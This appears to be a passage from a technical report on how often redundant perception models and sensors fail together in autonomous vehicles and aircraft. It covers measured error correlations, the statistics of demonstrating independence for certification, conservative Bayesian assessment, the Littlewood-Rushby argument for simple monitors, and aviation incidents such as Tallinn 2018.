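Mobileye's multiplication, BMW's statistical model and a train with two detectors all depend on how often two trained models miss the same object. Researchers have measured this by running two or more models on the same images, which is roughly the check EASA wants from applicants who duplicate a function.

Two detectors given the same image seem to share between a third and three-quarters of their errors, so the counts don't support assuming that they fail independently. Channels with different sensors probably share fewer errors, but published counts for them are hard to find.

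### Measuring the overlap

In *Differences in Detection*, Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher (2026) sort the labelled objects in a test set into four groups: those found by both models, only the first, only the second, and neither. If a car brakes when either model detects an obstacle, the last group contains the obstacles it would hit. They compare two detectors on COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs. The weaker detector still found some objects that the better one missed, so a second model can help even if it is worse than the first.

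Suppose each model is wrong on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and their errors have a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

When errors are rare, $\rho$ is close to the share of one model's errors that the other also makes. If each model is wrong once in 1,000 inputs and the correlation is 0.5, both are wrong about once in 2,000, so the second model only halves the misses. At this error rate, even a correlation of 0.01 makes joint errors 11 times as common as they would be if the models failed independently.

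Many papers report a similar measure called error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used in *Beyond accuracy* to compare image classifiers with people. Two models that are each right 95% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 90.5% of images by chance, so high agreement alone is weak evidence that they fail on the same images. Error consistency corrects for this chance agreement, and it equals $\rho$ when both models have the same error rate.

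### Six routes to the same mistake

Two teams can train their models separately and still end up with correlated errors for several reasons:

1. **The same scene and sensor.** If the sun washes out a pedestrian in the camera image, every model that uses the image loses the same information.
2. **Overlapping training data.** Models trained on the same roads lack examples of the same things.
3. **Shared labelling rules.** If annotators skip people who are mostly hidden behind cars, both models learn to ignore them.
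4. **A common pretrained network.** Developers often adapt a network that somebody else has already trained, and inherit its weaknesses.
5. **Similar training objectives.** Two models that earn the same reward for the same answers may come to rely on the same visual cues.
6. **Inputs that are hard for any model.** This is Eckhardt and Lee's explanation for separately written programs, and nothing in it depends on a person having written them.

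*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives a shorter list that includes shared data sets and shared pretrained networks. Most experiments change several of these factors at once, so they seldom show how much each one contributes.

### Different models, same camera

Machida (2019) proposed N-version machine learning, which applies N-version programming to trained models. The versions can differ in their inputs, their models, or both.

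Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared the two kinds of difference in a driving simulator. They mounted five cameras on a simulated car, 30 centimetres apart, and ran one detector on 2,000 images from each. They also ran five different detectors on the centre camera's images. For each setup they calculated how often at least one version was right about an object, counting false detections as errors too. The remainder is the share that every version got wrong:

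| Number of versions | All wrong, adding cameras | All wrong, adding models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 11.4% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.7% | 4.4% |

Adding a second model helped as much as adding four cameras. The comparison slightly understates the cameras' benefit, because the test scored all of them against the centre camera's view, and objects appear in slightly different places from the side. But a camera 30 centimetres away also captures nearly the same scene.

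Nagao and Machida then tried all 21 pairs from a pool of seven detectors. In pairs from the YOLO family, a popular series of fast detectors, both models were wrong about 15% of the time. In the best pair, FCOS and SSD, both were wrong 7% of the time. A rough estimate from their figures is that two of the YOLO models shared about 77% of their errors and FCOS and SSD shared about 36%, compared with about 20% if the errors had been independent.

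They conclude that detectors with different architectures complement each other better, and their results generally support this. But SSD and YOLOv5n, the worst of the 21 pairs, come from different families and shared about 69% of their errors. As with the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students, a buyer would have to measure how often a particular pair fails together.

These figures also apply only if the car can identify which detector is correct. On the usual accuracy score, which penalises false detections as well as misses, the best single detector scored 0.588. The best pair scored 0.591 when the system accepted detections from either model. A pair may be more useful than this small difference suggests for a car that mainly needs to avoid misses, but the extra detections would come with more false braking.

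### Different training data

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) made the clearest attempt to vary one thing at a time, though their study is fairly old and used very small networks. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, they trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters and tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. The networks in a pair could differ in their training images, their architecture (one had an extra layer), and the method of choosing their random starting values.

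With everything the same, the correlation between the networks' errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. Using different training images reduced it to 0.58 and 0.66. Adding a layer or changing the starting values made almost no difference. With all three different, the correlations were still 0.58 and 0.65.

This reduction in correlation helped less than it seems to, because the networks trained on different images were also less accurate. With the accuracies and correlations entered, the formula above gives a joint error rate of about 6.5% for letters, whether or not the networks shared training images. For photographs, the rate rose from about 22% with shared images to 26% with different ones. A manufacturer that reports only the correlation could therefore make a pair of networks look better even when they fail together more often.

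The different training images also came from two halves of one collection, so neither network was trained on any kind of image missing from that collection. Networks from two manufacturers that collect data in different countries might share fewer failures, though this experiment can't show how many fewer.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, studied larger networks that outline organs and tumours in medical images. In one test, they trained networks on five different but overlapping selections of eye photographs. They counted the worst third of results as failures and expressed the overlap as an effective number of models,

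$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

where $M$ is the actual number and $\rho$ the average correlation between their failures. Five networks had an effective number of only 1.26. This is a way of expressing correlation, and it doesn't mean that the fifth network would never catch anything, but it's a poor return on five networks.

### Shared labels

Two models trained on different images can still miss the same things if their labels omit the same kinds of objects. Annotators originally marked about 37,000 objects in COCO's 5,000 validation images. According to Theodoridis and colleagues, two later projects marked 41,000 and 47,000 in the same images. A detector trained on labels with similar omissions learns to treat some visible objects as background, and a test that uses the original labels won't count those objects as misses.

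Labelling errors also spread from one data set to another. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) examines data sets derived from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It selects images on which two quite different models agree, then compares their shared answer with the labels. That answer disagreed with the derived data sets' labels 1.7 to 5.8 times as often as with corrected ImageNet labels, which suggests that the derived labels contain many mistakes.

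Wrong labels in a test can also make two correct models appear to fail together.

Automatic labelling may make two products perform even more alike. Choi and colleagues compared two systems for outlining abdominal organs, one trained partly on labels that the other helped produce. The correlation between their scores was 0.98 on CT scans and 0.92 on MRI scans. Both systems also used the same basic design, so the labels may not be the main cause.

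### A shared pretrained network

In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues kept 11 public pretrained networks fixed and trained four small output layers on top of each one for each of five medical tasks. They measured how closely each model's outlines matched the correct ones in every image, then calculated the correlation between models' scores.

The average correlation was 0.87 to 0.96, depending on the task, for models that shared a pretrained network or used two sizes of network from the same release. It was 0.23 to 0.68 for the rest. A supplier that trains two output layers on one pretrained network therefore has nearly two copies of the same model.

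Choosing different pretrained networks helped, but groups of four had an average effective number of only 1.56 to 2.92 networks.

Developers usually adjust the whole pretrained network for their own task instead of keeping it fixed. When Choi and colleagues did this for one of the eye tasks, the correlation between models that started from different networks rose from 0.31 to 0.66 at the faster of two training speeds, and the effective number for four models fell from 2.42 to 1.65. On images of polyps, the models' similarity hardly changed. Two suppliers that start from different networks could therefore lose much of the difference if they train on the same data.

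*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains why repeating only the later training is not enough. The mathematics is the same as Eckhardt and Lee's, with variation between pretrained networks in place of variation between inputs. Suppose one pretraining run in ten produces a network that can't recognise a person in a wheelchair, however it is trained afterwards. Two models that share a pretrained network will both miss that person with a probability of one in ten, compared with one in a hundred if their networks were pretrained separately.

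### Different training objectives

Five of the 11 pretrained networks had broadly the same architecture but were trained differently. For example, one learned to match photographs to captions, while another learned to fill in hidden parts of an image. The correlation between these networks ranged from 0.24 to 0.78, compared with at least 0.96 between models that shared one of these networks. This suggests that two networks can differ considerably even with similar architectures. However, the five also learned from different images, so the differences can't be attributed to their training objectives alone.

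A more direct approach is to train two models together and penalise them for making the same mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues tried this with handwritten letters. A mild penalty reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's accuracy by nearly one percentage point. A strong penalty reduced the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. The networks became more different mostly by making new mistakes.

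### Inputs that are hard for everyone

*C-MASS* (2024) uses real driving data to show that a lidar detector is more likely to miss an object when fewer laser points hit it. An object 100 metres away gets about a quarter as many points as at 50 metres, so every detector that uses the lidar is weakest on the same distant objects.

Errors that models share also tend to persist when the image is altered. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) alters images that a model has misclassified. In one set of tests, the model kept its wrong answer 61% of the time if at least three-quarters of the models from other families had given the same answer, and 27% of the time if no more than a quarter had. In another set, the figures were 19% and 6%. The comparison doesn't control for each model's confidence, but it suggests that small changes to the image are least useful against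 the errors that a second model would share.

Gottschalk and colleagues found something similar when they grouped images by how uncertain their networks were. The correlation between errors was between 0.23 and 0.45 in the least certain eighth of images and almost 1 in the most certain eighth. The most certain group presumably contained few errors, and some of those may have been wrong labels. But if both networks are confidently wrong, the car can't detect the error from a low confidence score or a disagreement between them.

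Checking a model's answers with a different model helps somewhat. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), models pointed to objects in images, and a second attempt by the same model repeated 64% to 83% of its errors. A closer look by the same model caught 40% to 50% of the errors that remained after earlier checks, compared with 68% to 78% for a different model. However, using a different model also meant setting aside about twice as many answers. When both approaches set aside the same number, the different model reduced the error rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

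### Cameras, radar and lidar

Using different sensors removes the most obvious cause of shared errors, but bad weather can affect several sensors at once. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed what can go wrong with each type. The main effects of weather, light and dirt are:

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
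| Rain or snow | Drops or ice obscure the lens | Drops and flakes scatter the laser light | Water or ice on the cover weakens the signal |
| Fog | Loses contrast and range | Loses range | Little affected |
| Glare | Can lose part or all of the image | Some added noise | Little affected |
| Mud or dirt on the sensor | Blind spots | Blind spots | Weaker signal |

Pairing a camera with a radar-and-lidar channel helps most in glare, because the radar and lidar still work well. In fog, the camera and lidar both get worse, so the system relies mostly on the radar. Radar can also produce false detections when its signal bounces off several surfaces. In heavy snow, all three sensors may get worse at once.

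The table shows only which sensors a condition affects, not whether they will all miss the same pedestrian. A slightly weaker radar signal may still be good enough. A safety case needs to state how often both channels miss the same object.

Fog can act like Eckhardt and Lee's hard inputs, even if the channels fail independently within each kind of weather. Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one obstacle in 1,000 in clear weather and one in ten in fog, and that 1% of obstacles appear in fog. Each channel misses about two obstacles in 1,000 overall, so multiplying the two rates gives about four joint misses in a million. The true figure is about 101 in a million, nearly all of them in fog. A manufacturer that tested only in clear weather would measure a joint miss rate of one in a million.

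There is little evidence to settle whether real sensors fail together. Weast assumed that the two channels were independent and did not measure how often they failed together. Berk et al. (2017) modelled how dependence between sensors affects a majority vote, and Berk et al. (2018) listed the dependence between different sensor technologies as a topic that still needed detailed study.

Later work concentrated on estimating each sensor's reliability. This normally requires someone to label every object, so several researchers have tried to infer each sensor's errors by comparing it with the others. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried this on Waymo driving data in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*. Their estimates could come close to the true reliabilities but depended on the settings they chose. *Validating an Approach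 to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* describes a test of a similar method on five overlapping sensors, with human labels and a high-resolution lidar as the reference. Such data would also let researchers directly count how often sensors miss the same object.

Possenti and colleagues have released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to camera, lidar and radar recordings. They show how the faults change the recordings but don't count the objects that detectors then miss. The software could make it easier to test whether detectors fail on the same inputs, although the result would depend on whether its artificial rain affected all three sensors as real rain does.

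Studies of sensor fusion provide indirect evidence. *RAF* (2026) tests systems that combine camera, lidar and radar data in bad weather. Adding lidar to one camera-and-radar system raised its detection score from 41.5 to 66.4, so lidar was providing information that the other sensors lacked. Adding a camera to lidar and radar consistently improved detection in normal weather but sometimes worsened it in bad weather. With separate channels, a dirty camera couldn't degrade the lidar's detections in this way, but the car would then be relying on the lidar channel alone.

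The closest thing to a controlled experiment used toy data. Gottschalk and colleagues showed each of five networks a three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The average correlation between their errors was about 0.25, compared with 0.67 for five networks that all saw the same images of letters. At least one of the five digit networks was right 97% of the time. With independent errors at the same accuracies, that figure would have been about 99.9%, so all five failed together roughly 30 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

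### Which differences help most

On this evidence, the best way to make two learned channels fail differently is to give them different information about the scene, ideally from different types of sensor. Different pretraining is the next most effective option. Separate training sets from the same source help less than people might expect, and changing the random initialization or slightly altering the architecture does almost nothing. This ranking is tentative because the experiments used different tasks, and testing all these differences on one driving task might change it.

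A person may share fewer errors with a network than a second network would. *LAION-C* (2025), a test that uses unusual distorted images, found an error consistency of only 0.15 to 0.45 between people and vision models. This lends some support to using human supervisors, provided they are paying attention.

### From common errors to rare hazards

Most of these experiments measure errors far too common for a safety-critical system. Gottschalk and colleagues' networks were wrong on about a tenth of letters and more than a quarter of photographs, and Choi and colleagues counted a third of all results as failures. BMW's example allows one failure in two million encounters, and the overlap between common errors is weak evidence of how much errors that rare would overlap.

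The overlap could be smaller for rare hazards if each one tends to defeat a particular sensor. It could also be larger, because testing may leave mostly the shared weaknesses, as with conventional software. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate language models were more highly correlated, even when the models came from different companies. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) points out that rare conditions also tend to be scarce in everyone's training data.

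Simulators can produce rare situations on demand, but only those that somebody thought to include. Artificial faults have a similar limitation. In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) injected faults into systems with several perception models and found that regularly restoring the models made the systems more reliable. Restoring a model can repair damage from a fault or a cyberattack, but the restored model still has every blind spot it had after training.

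Finally, most benchmarks score single images, while a car sees an obstacle many times as it approaches. Weast asks whether a sensor has failed if it identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames. If two channels both miss a pedestrian in one frame, the car may lose only a fraction of a second, but if they both miss the pedestrian for two seconds, it may not stop in time. A certification test would therefore have to measure how often both channels miss the same obstacle for long enough to cause a collision, separately for rain, fog, darkness and other difficult conditions.

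## Can independence be demonstrated at certification failure rates?

An applicant who wants to multiply two channels' failure probabilities has to show that the channels hardly ever fail together. No practical amount of testing can show this at the rates authorities set for catastrophic failures, because it takes about as much testing as showing that the whole system is safe. Testing is feasible at rates nearer one in 100,000. Engineers can demonstrate somewhat lower rates by also using what they knew before the tests, or by making one channel so simple that it may have no faults.

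### Ruling out a small correlation

Suppose two channels each fail on one demand in 10,000, where a demand is an occasion on which they need to act, such as an obstacle in the road. With $p$ as that probability and $\rho$ as the correlation between their failures, the formula already applied to perception models, $p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$, gives these rates of joint failure:

| Correlation | Both fail | Compared with independent channels |
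|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million demands | The same |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 50 million | Twice as often |
| 0.001 | 1 in 9 million | 11 times as often |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | About 100 times as often |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1,000 times as often |

If two channels each fail with probability $p$ per demand and their failures have correlation $\rho$, joint failures are about $1 + \rho/p$ times as common as independence predicts. To keep them within twice the independent figure, the correlation can be no larger than $p$, which here is 0.0001. More reliable channels therefore need stronger evidence of independence. If each failed once in a million demands, the applicant would have to rule out correlations above one in a million. Experiments on pairs of perception models have rarely found correlations below 0.2.

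A correlation of 0.01 means that channel B fails on about 1% of the demands on which channel A fails. To rule out a correlation this high with 95% confidence, the applicant must see A fail about 300 times while B works every time, which takes three million demands. Ruling out a correlation of 0.0001 takes 15,000 failures of A, or 150 million demands. Even an independent pair would probably fail together at least once in that many demands, so the applicant would need to plan a longer test that allows a few joint failures.

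### Testing the pair as a whole

The applicant could instead ignore the correlation and count how often the pair fails. The pair then needs as much testing as a single program: about $3/\lambda$ failure-free hours for 95% confidence, or three billion hours for a rate of one failure per billion hours. If the pair fails once during the test, the total rises to about $4.7/\lambda$ hours.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even ten thousand copies running continuously would take 114 years, on average, to produce a single failure.

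Cars have less extreme targets, but demonstrating them still takes a lot of driving. In BMW's example of a vehicle stopped partly in the lane, the system is allowed to fail in one encounter in two million. Showing this directly takes six million encounters without a failure, or 300 million hours of driving at one encounter every 50 hours.

Engineers can test some systems much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to demonstrate the same one-in-a-billion target if each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight controller that processes ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, while a system that receives one input a month would need 16 days. An emergency shutdown system for a reactor is more like the second case. Automatic emergency braking also acts rarely, but each test has to reproduce what the cameras and lidar would record, and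 someone has to determine the correct response.

Fixing the faults that testing reveals doesn't solve the problem either. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a command and control system in which nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time to failure less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later fixes remove faults that cause failures less often.

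According to Daniels and Tudor, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but also says that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Why testing the channels separately looks cheap

Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions of a program that vote once a second. Each version fails on one execution in a million. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same execution is about

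$$3p^2 = 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

There are 3,600 executions in an hour, so the system fails about once in 100 million hours.

A manufacturer could establish the one in a million figure for each version with three million executions, which take 35 days. Testing the voting system directly to the combined figure would take about 32,000 years. The saving comes entirely from assuming independence. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli can say only that the probability of failure in an hour lies somewhere between zero and about one in 100. Mobileye's plan to validate each perception channel with tens of thousands of hours of recordings relies on the same assumption to reduce testing.

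A long test can also make dependent channels look independent. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. After 100 years of testing, the manufacturer would see about nine failures of each version and most likely no joint failures. It might conclude that the versions were independent and that joint failures occurred about once in ten billion hours. The actual rate would be about 1,000 times higher.

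Experiments can show that channels are dependent, but Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't show independence at very low failure rates. The channels an applicant wants to certify fail too rarely to study in this way.

Evidence from earlier projects adds little. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all $n$ of its previous uses. An observer who started with no opinion of the method should put the chance of another success at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. If a company had built ten dissimilar pairs and somehow knew that all ten were nearly independent, the chance that the eleventh was too would be 11 in 12, which leaves far too much doubt for a claim of one in 100 million.

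In *Conservative Bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 Software-Based System*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) describe an informal practice in which assessors estimate each channel's failure probability cautiously, then multiply the two estimates, hoping the caution makes up for any dependence. They base their own bounds on the assessor's confidence that the pair fails no more often than two independent channels would.

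In a simple version of this, each channel is known to fail on one demand in 10,000, and the assessor is 99% sure that the pair is no worse than independent. In the remaining 1% of cases, the second channel might add nothing, so the pair might fail as often as one channel does. The assessor can then claim only

$$0.99 \times 10^{-8} + 0.01 \times 10^{-4} \approx 10^{-6}$$

A 1% doubt about independence therefore raises the estimated probability of joint failure as much as a correlation of 0.01 would. To claim a probability of even one in 50 million, the assessor would have to be 99.99% sure of independence.

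### How long does a failure last?

If two channels each fail once in 10,000 hours, multiplying their failure rates gives $10^{-8}$ per hour squared. To convert this to an hourly rate, the applicant has to state how long a failure lasts. If failures start at unrelated times and each lasts for a time $T$, they overlap at a rate of about $2\lambda^2T$, where $\lambda$ is the failure rate of each channel. Rail engineers use this formula for pairs of computers.

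By that formula, Mobileye's figure of 100 million hours for such a pair is right if each failure lasts about half an hour. A broken camera might fail for that long, but a detector might miss a pedestrian for only a second or two.

Shorter failures make the pair look far more reliable, but only because they are less likely to overlap by chance. If heavy snow makes both channels miss the same pedestrian, their failures start together, however unlikely a chance overlap would have been.

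### Adding evidence from before the test

Littlewood and Strigini show that a successful test is weak evidence by itself. If an observer with no prior opinion watches a program run for $t$ hours without failing, then, on one standard way of representing that ignorance, the program has an even chance of running for another $t$ hours without failure. An assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million hours without failure essentially has to believe the program is that reliable before the test starts.

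Assessors usually know something about a system before a test, for example from simulations or from how engineers developed it. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires the assessor to say how likely every possible failure rate is. Few people can justify such a detailed belief, and when a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on that belief.

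Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less of the assessor, who states only one or two beliefs. The method then uses the least favourable set of detailed beliefs consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to automated cars. The target is 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who caused about 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. The manufacturer's goal is a death rate 100 times lower.

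Let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the car meets the manufacturer's goal $\epsilon$, and let $p$ be the human rate. The number of miles needed without a death is then about

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{0.95\,(1-\theta)}{0.05\,\theta}\right)$$

An assessor who starts 90% confident needs 69 million miles of driving, and one who starts 10% confident needs 476 million. A RAND Corporation study that used no prior beliefs arrived at 275 million. An assessor who starts 95% confident needs no driving, so the argument for the initial confidence matters at least as much as the driving. The method also cannot support any claim stronger than the manufacturer's goal, however far the cars drive.

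*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that the method could make road testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from conventional safety subsystems, which engineers can verify by established methods. But if the assessor is 90% confident because the car has two learned channels that supposedly fail independently, the calculation relies on the independence that the applicant was supposed to demonstrate.

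For a stricter limit of about 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, the formula requires 186 million miles if there are no deaths, but 3.9 billion miles if there is one. The requirement rises so much because, in the least favourable case, a car that met the goal would be practically perfect, so a death would be strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

Software updates and new cities also weaken the evidence. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. This is partly because the assessor has given no direct reason to think the new version meets the goal, only that it is probably no worse than the old one.

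*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend the method to calculate the worst-case probability that software will keep running without a failure. This probability is closer to what a fleet's operator wants to know than an upper limit on the software's failure rate.

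The record of past failures also has to show what kind each failure was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can either intervene when the car is safe or fail to intervene when it isn't. Recording the kind of mistake makes no difference until the monitor makes one. After that, an assessor whose log doesn't show which kind it was can regain 95% confidence if the monitor makes enough further decisions without a mistake. An assessor with the same prior beliefs who knows the kind may never regain any confidence, because those beliefs allow for the possibility that a good monitor would almost never make that kind of mistake.

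Using the less detailed log therefore leads to a more optimistic conclusion, even with a method designed to be cautious. The second assessor can correct this only with evidence that even good monitors make each kind of mistake at some minimum rate. An applicant with two channels has a similar reason to record which channel failed and how, not just whether the vehicle stayed safe.

All these methods can treat the vehicle or the pair of channels as one system, which avoids assuming independence. When the prior evidence is good, they usefully reduce the testing needed, but nowhere near enough to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion from a few thousand hours.

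### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities is justified. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. It was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

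They call a channel "perfect" if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it is used. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

The reasoning takes three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system can't fail, so a system failure requires A to fail and B to be imperfect.
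2. Nobody knows how often an imperfect B would fail along with A, so assume the worst, that it fails every time A does.
3. B's perfection is a fact about its whole design and doesn't change from one demand to the next. Learning that A failed on a difficult demand therefore says nothing about whether B is perfect, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The third step does not hold when both channels are known to be fallible, because A's failure suggests that the demand is hard, and B is also more likely to fail on a hard demand.

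In practice, assessors don't know $p_A$ and $p_B$, and evidence about one may affect what they believe about the other. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a probability $C$ that something common to both channels defeats them, and pessimistically assume that the system then always fails. The limit becomes approximately

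$$C + P_A \times P_B$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's estimates. With $C$ at one in 100,000, $P_A$ at one in 1,000 and $P_B$ at one in 100, the system fails on no more than about two demands in 100,000. Half of that comes from $C$. Improving both channels to one in 10,000 would reduce the product to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000. UK nuclear guidance recommends not claiming a smaller probability than that for common causes.

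### Why this favours a simple monitor

Littlewood and Rushby extend the result to a monitor that watches a working channel and raises an alarm. The rate of undetected failures is then at most the working channel's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus the rate of failures from anything the channel and monitor share, such as a sensor.

Suppose a learned component makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for a well-verified channel. At one in 10,000, undetected errors would occur once in ten million hours, before counting shared causes. That rate equals aviation's limit for hazardous failures and is 100 times the limit for catastrophic ones.

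This argument does not help when the second channel is a neural network. A pedestrian detector misses some pedestrians, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and the formula gives the first channel's failure rate unchanged. The second network may still catch many errors, but the applicant has to measure how many. By contrast, a simple monitor that checks whether a planned route stays on a mapped taxiway has a real chance of being free of faults, and engineers can increase that chance by proving that the code meets its specification.

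The result also gives some support to the aviation rule that allows a level C channel with a level A monitor, since level A development is meant to give confidence that the monitor has no serious faults. It gives less support to using two complex level B programs, because it may not be credible that either is perfect.

### Doubts about the perfect channel

Critics have mainly argued that an assessor's estimates of the probabilities of "A fails" and "B is imperfect" may be dependent, even if the events themselves are independent once those probabilities are known. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues returned to this problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, for a "quasi-perfect" channel, which does not have to be completely perfect.

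Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) also addressed it, with a rule that Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that $p_B$ is too, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million. The rule doesn't require the two beliefs to be independent, but it places no bound on the system's failure probability in the other 15% of cases.

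The product can also give a misleading impression of the risk to a fleet. A one in 10,000 chance of imperfection applies to the monitor's design, which every copy shares, so either the monitors catch every dangerous error in every aircraft or they all have the same fault. In the second case, the fleet could have a dangerous undetected error every 1,000 flight hours until somebody finds the fault. The average over both cases is low, but an authority might reasonably care about the second case by itself.

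Software that meets its specification perfectly can also check the wrong thing. Littlewood and Rushby describe an American Airlines Airbus A300 that stalled several times in 1997. Its monitoring equipment was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset part of the electronics, as specified, and the cockpit displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover.

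This is a particular problem for perception, because a monitor has to infer from sensor readings whether a person is there. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the accuracy of such an inference varies between occasions, so engineers have to treat it as a failure rate and can't include it in the claim of perfection. A laser-based obstacle check could have flawless software and still miss someone in a black coat. The manufacturer would therefore have to measure how often the check and the network miss the same person.

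## What dissimilar systems have done in service

Nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion by testing, but aircraft with dissimilar flight computers have carried passengers since the 1980s, and investigators have closely examined some of the computers' failures. When redundant channels failed together, they usually shared a requirement, a signal or a rule for comparing results. People often survived because something simpler still worked, such as a trim wheel or the brake pedals.

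| Case | What was redundant | What was shared | What failed | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320, Tallinn, 2018 | Two primary and two dissimilar secondary computers for pitch | A trim mechanism (primary computers); landing-gear data (secondary computers) | All computer control of pitch | A mechanical trim wheel |
| Airbus A330, Taipei, 2020 | Three primary computers, plus dissimilar secondary ones | The pilot's inputs and a weakness in timing | All three primary computers | Manual braking |
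| Airbus A330, off Western Australia, 2008 | Three air-data units | One algorithm for filtering their readings | One unit, then the algorithm | The false command lasted less than two seconds |
| Airbus A320, Cancún to Newark, 2025 | Two primary computers, plus dissimilar secondary ones | One vulnerable version of the primary computer | Probably one primary computer | The autopilot corrected the dive |
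| Ariane 501 rocket, 1996 | Two guidance units | Hardware, software and requirements | Both units | No working backup; the rocket broke up |
| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | Radar, lidar and cameras | Tracking and braking software | Prediction of a pedestrian's path | A second braking system was switched off |

### Tallinn: both types of computer lost

Two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) normally control an A320's pitch. If neither can, one of two dissimilar secondary computers (SECs) takes over. On 28 February 2018, a training flight at Tallinn lost all four. The Estonian Safety Investigation Bureau's *Accident, Loss of Control with Airbus A320-214 near Tallinn Airport on 28.02.2018* (2019) found that the ELACs and SECs failed for different reasons.

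Both ELACs relied on switches in the mechanism that moves the horizontal stabiliser. The switches signal when a pilot is moving it by hand with the trim wheel. The oil in this mechanism was almost twice as thick as it should have been, which probably made the switches unreliable. The crew was practising landing and taking off again without stopping, and after each touchdown the instructor held the trim wheel, as Airbus's procedure allowed. Several times, the erratic switch signals made an ELAC stop controlling pitch.

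On four landings that day, this left no ELAC controlling pitch, and the secondary computers took over. Each time, the crew reset at least one ELAC and continued.

On the fifth occasion, the left main wheels had just bounced off the runway for about a second. An SEC uses different control rules on the ground and in the air, and it switches to the flight rules if a main landing gear leg carries no weight for more than 1.02 seconds. Its command and monitoring units run on separate clocks. One unit timed the bounce at just over the limit and calculated elevator commands for flight, while the other timed it at just under and calculated them for the ground. The SEC treated the difference as a fault and stopped controlling the elevators. The other SEC had the same landing-gear data and did the same almost simultaneously.

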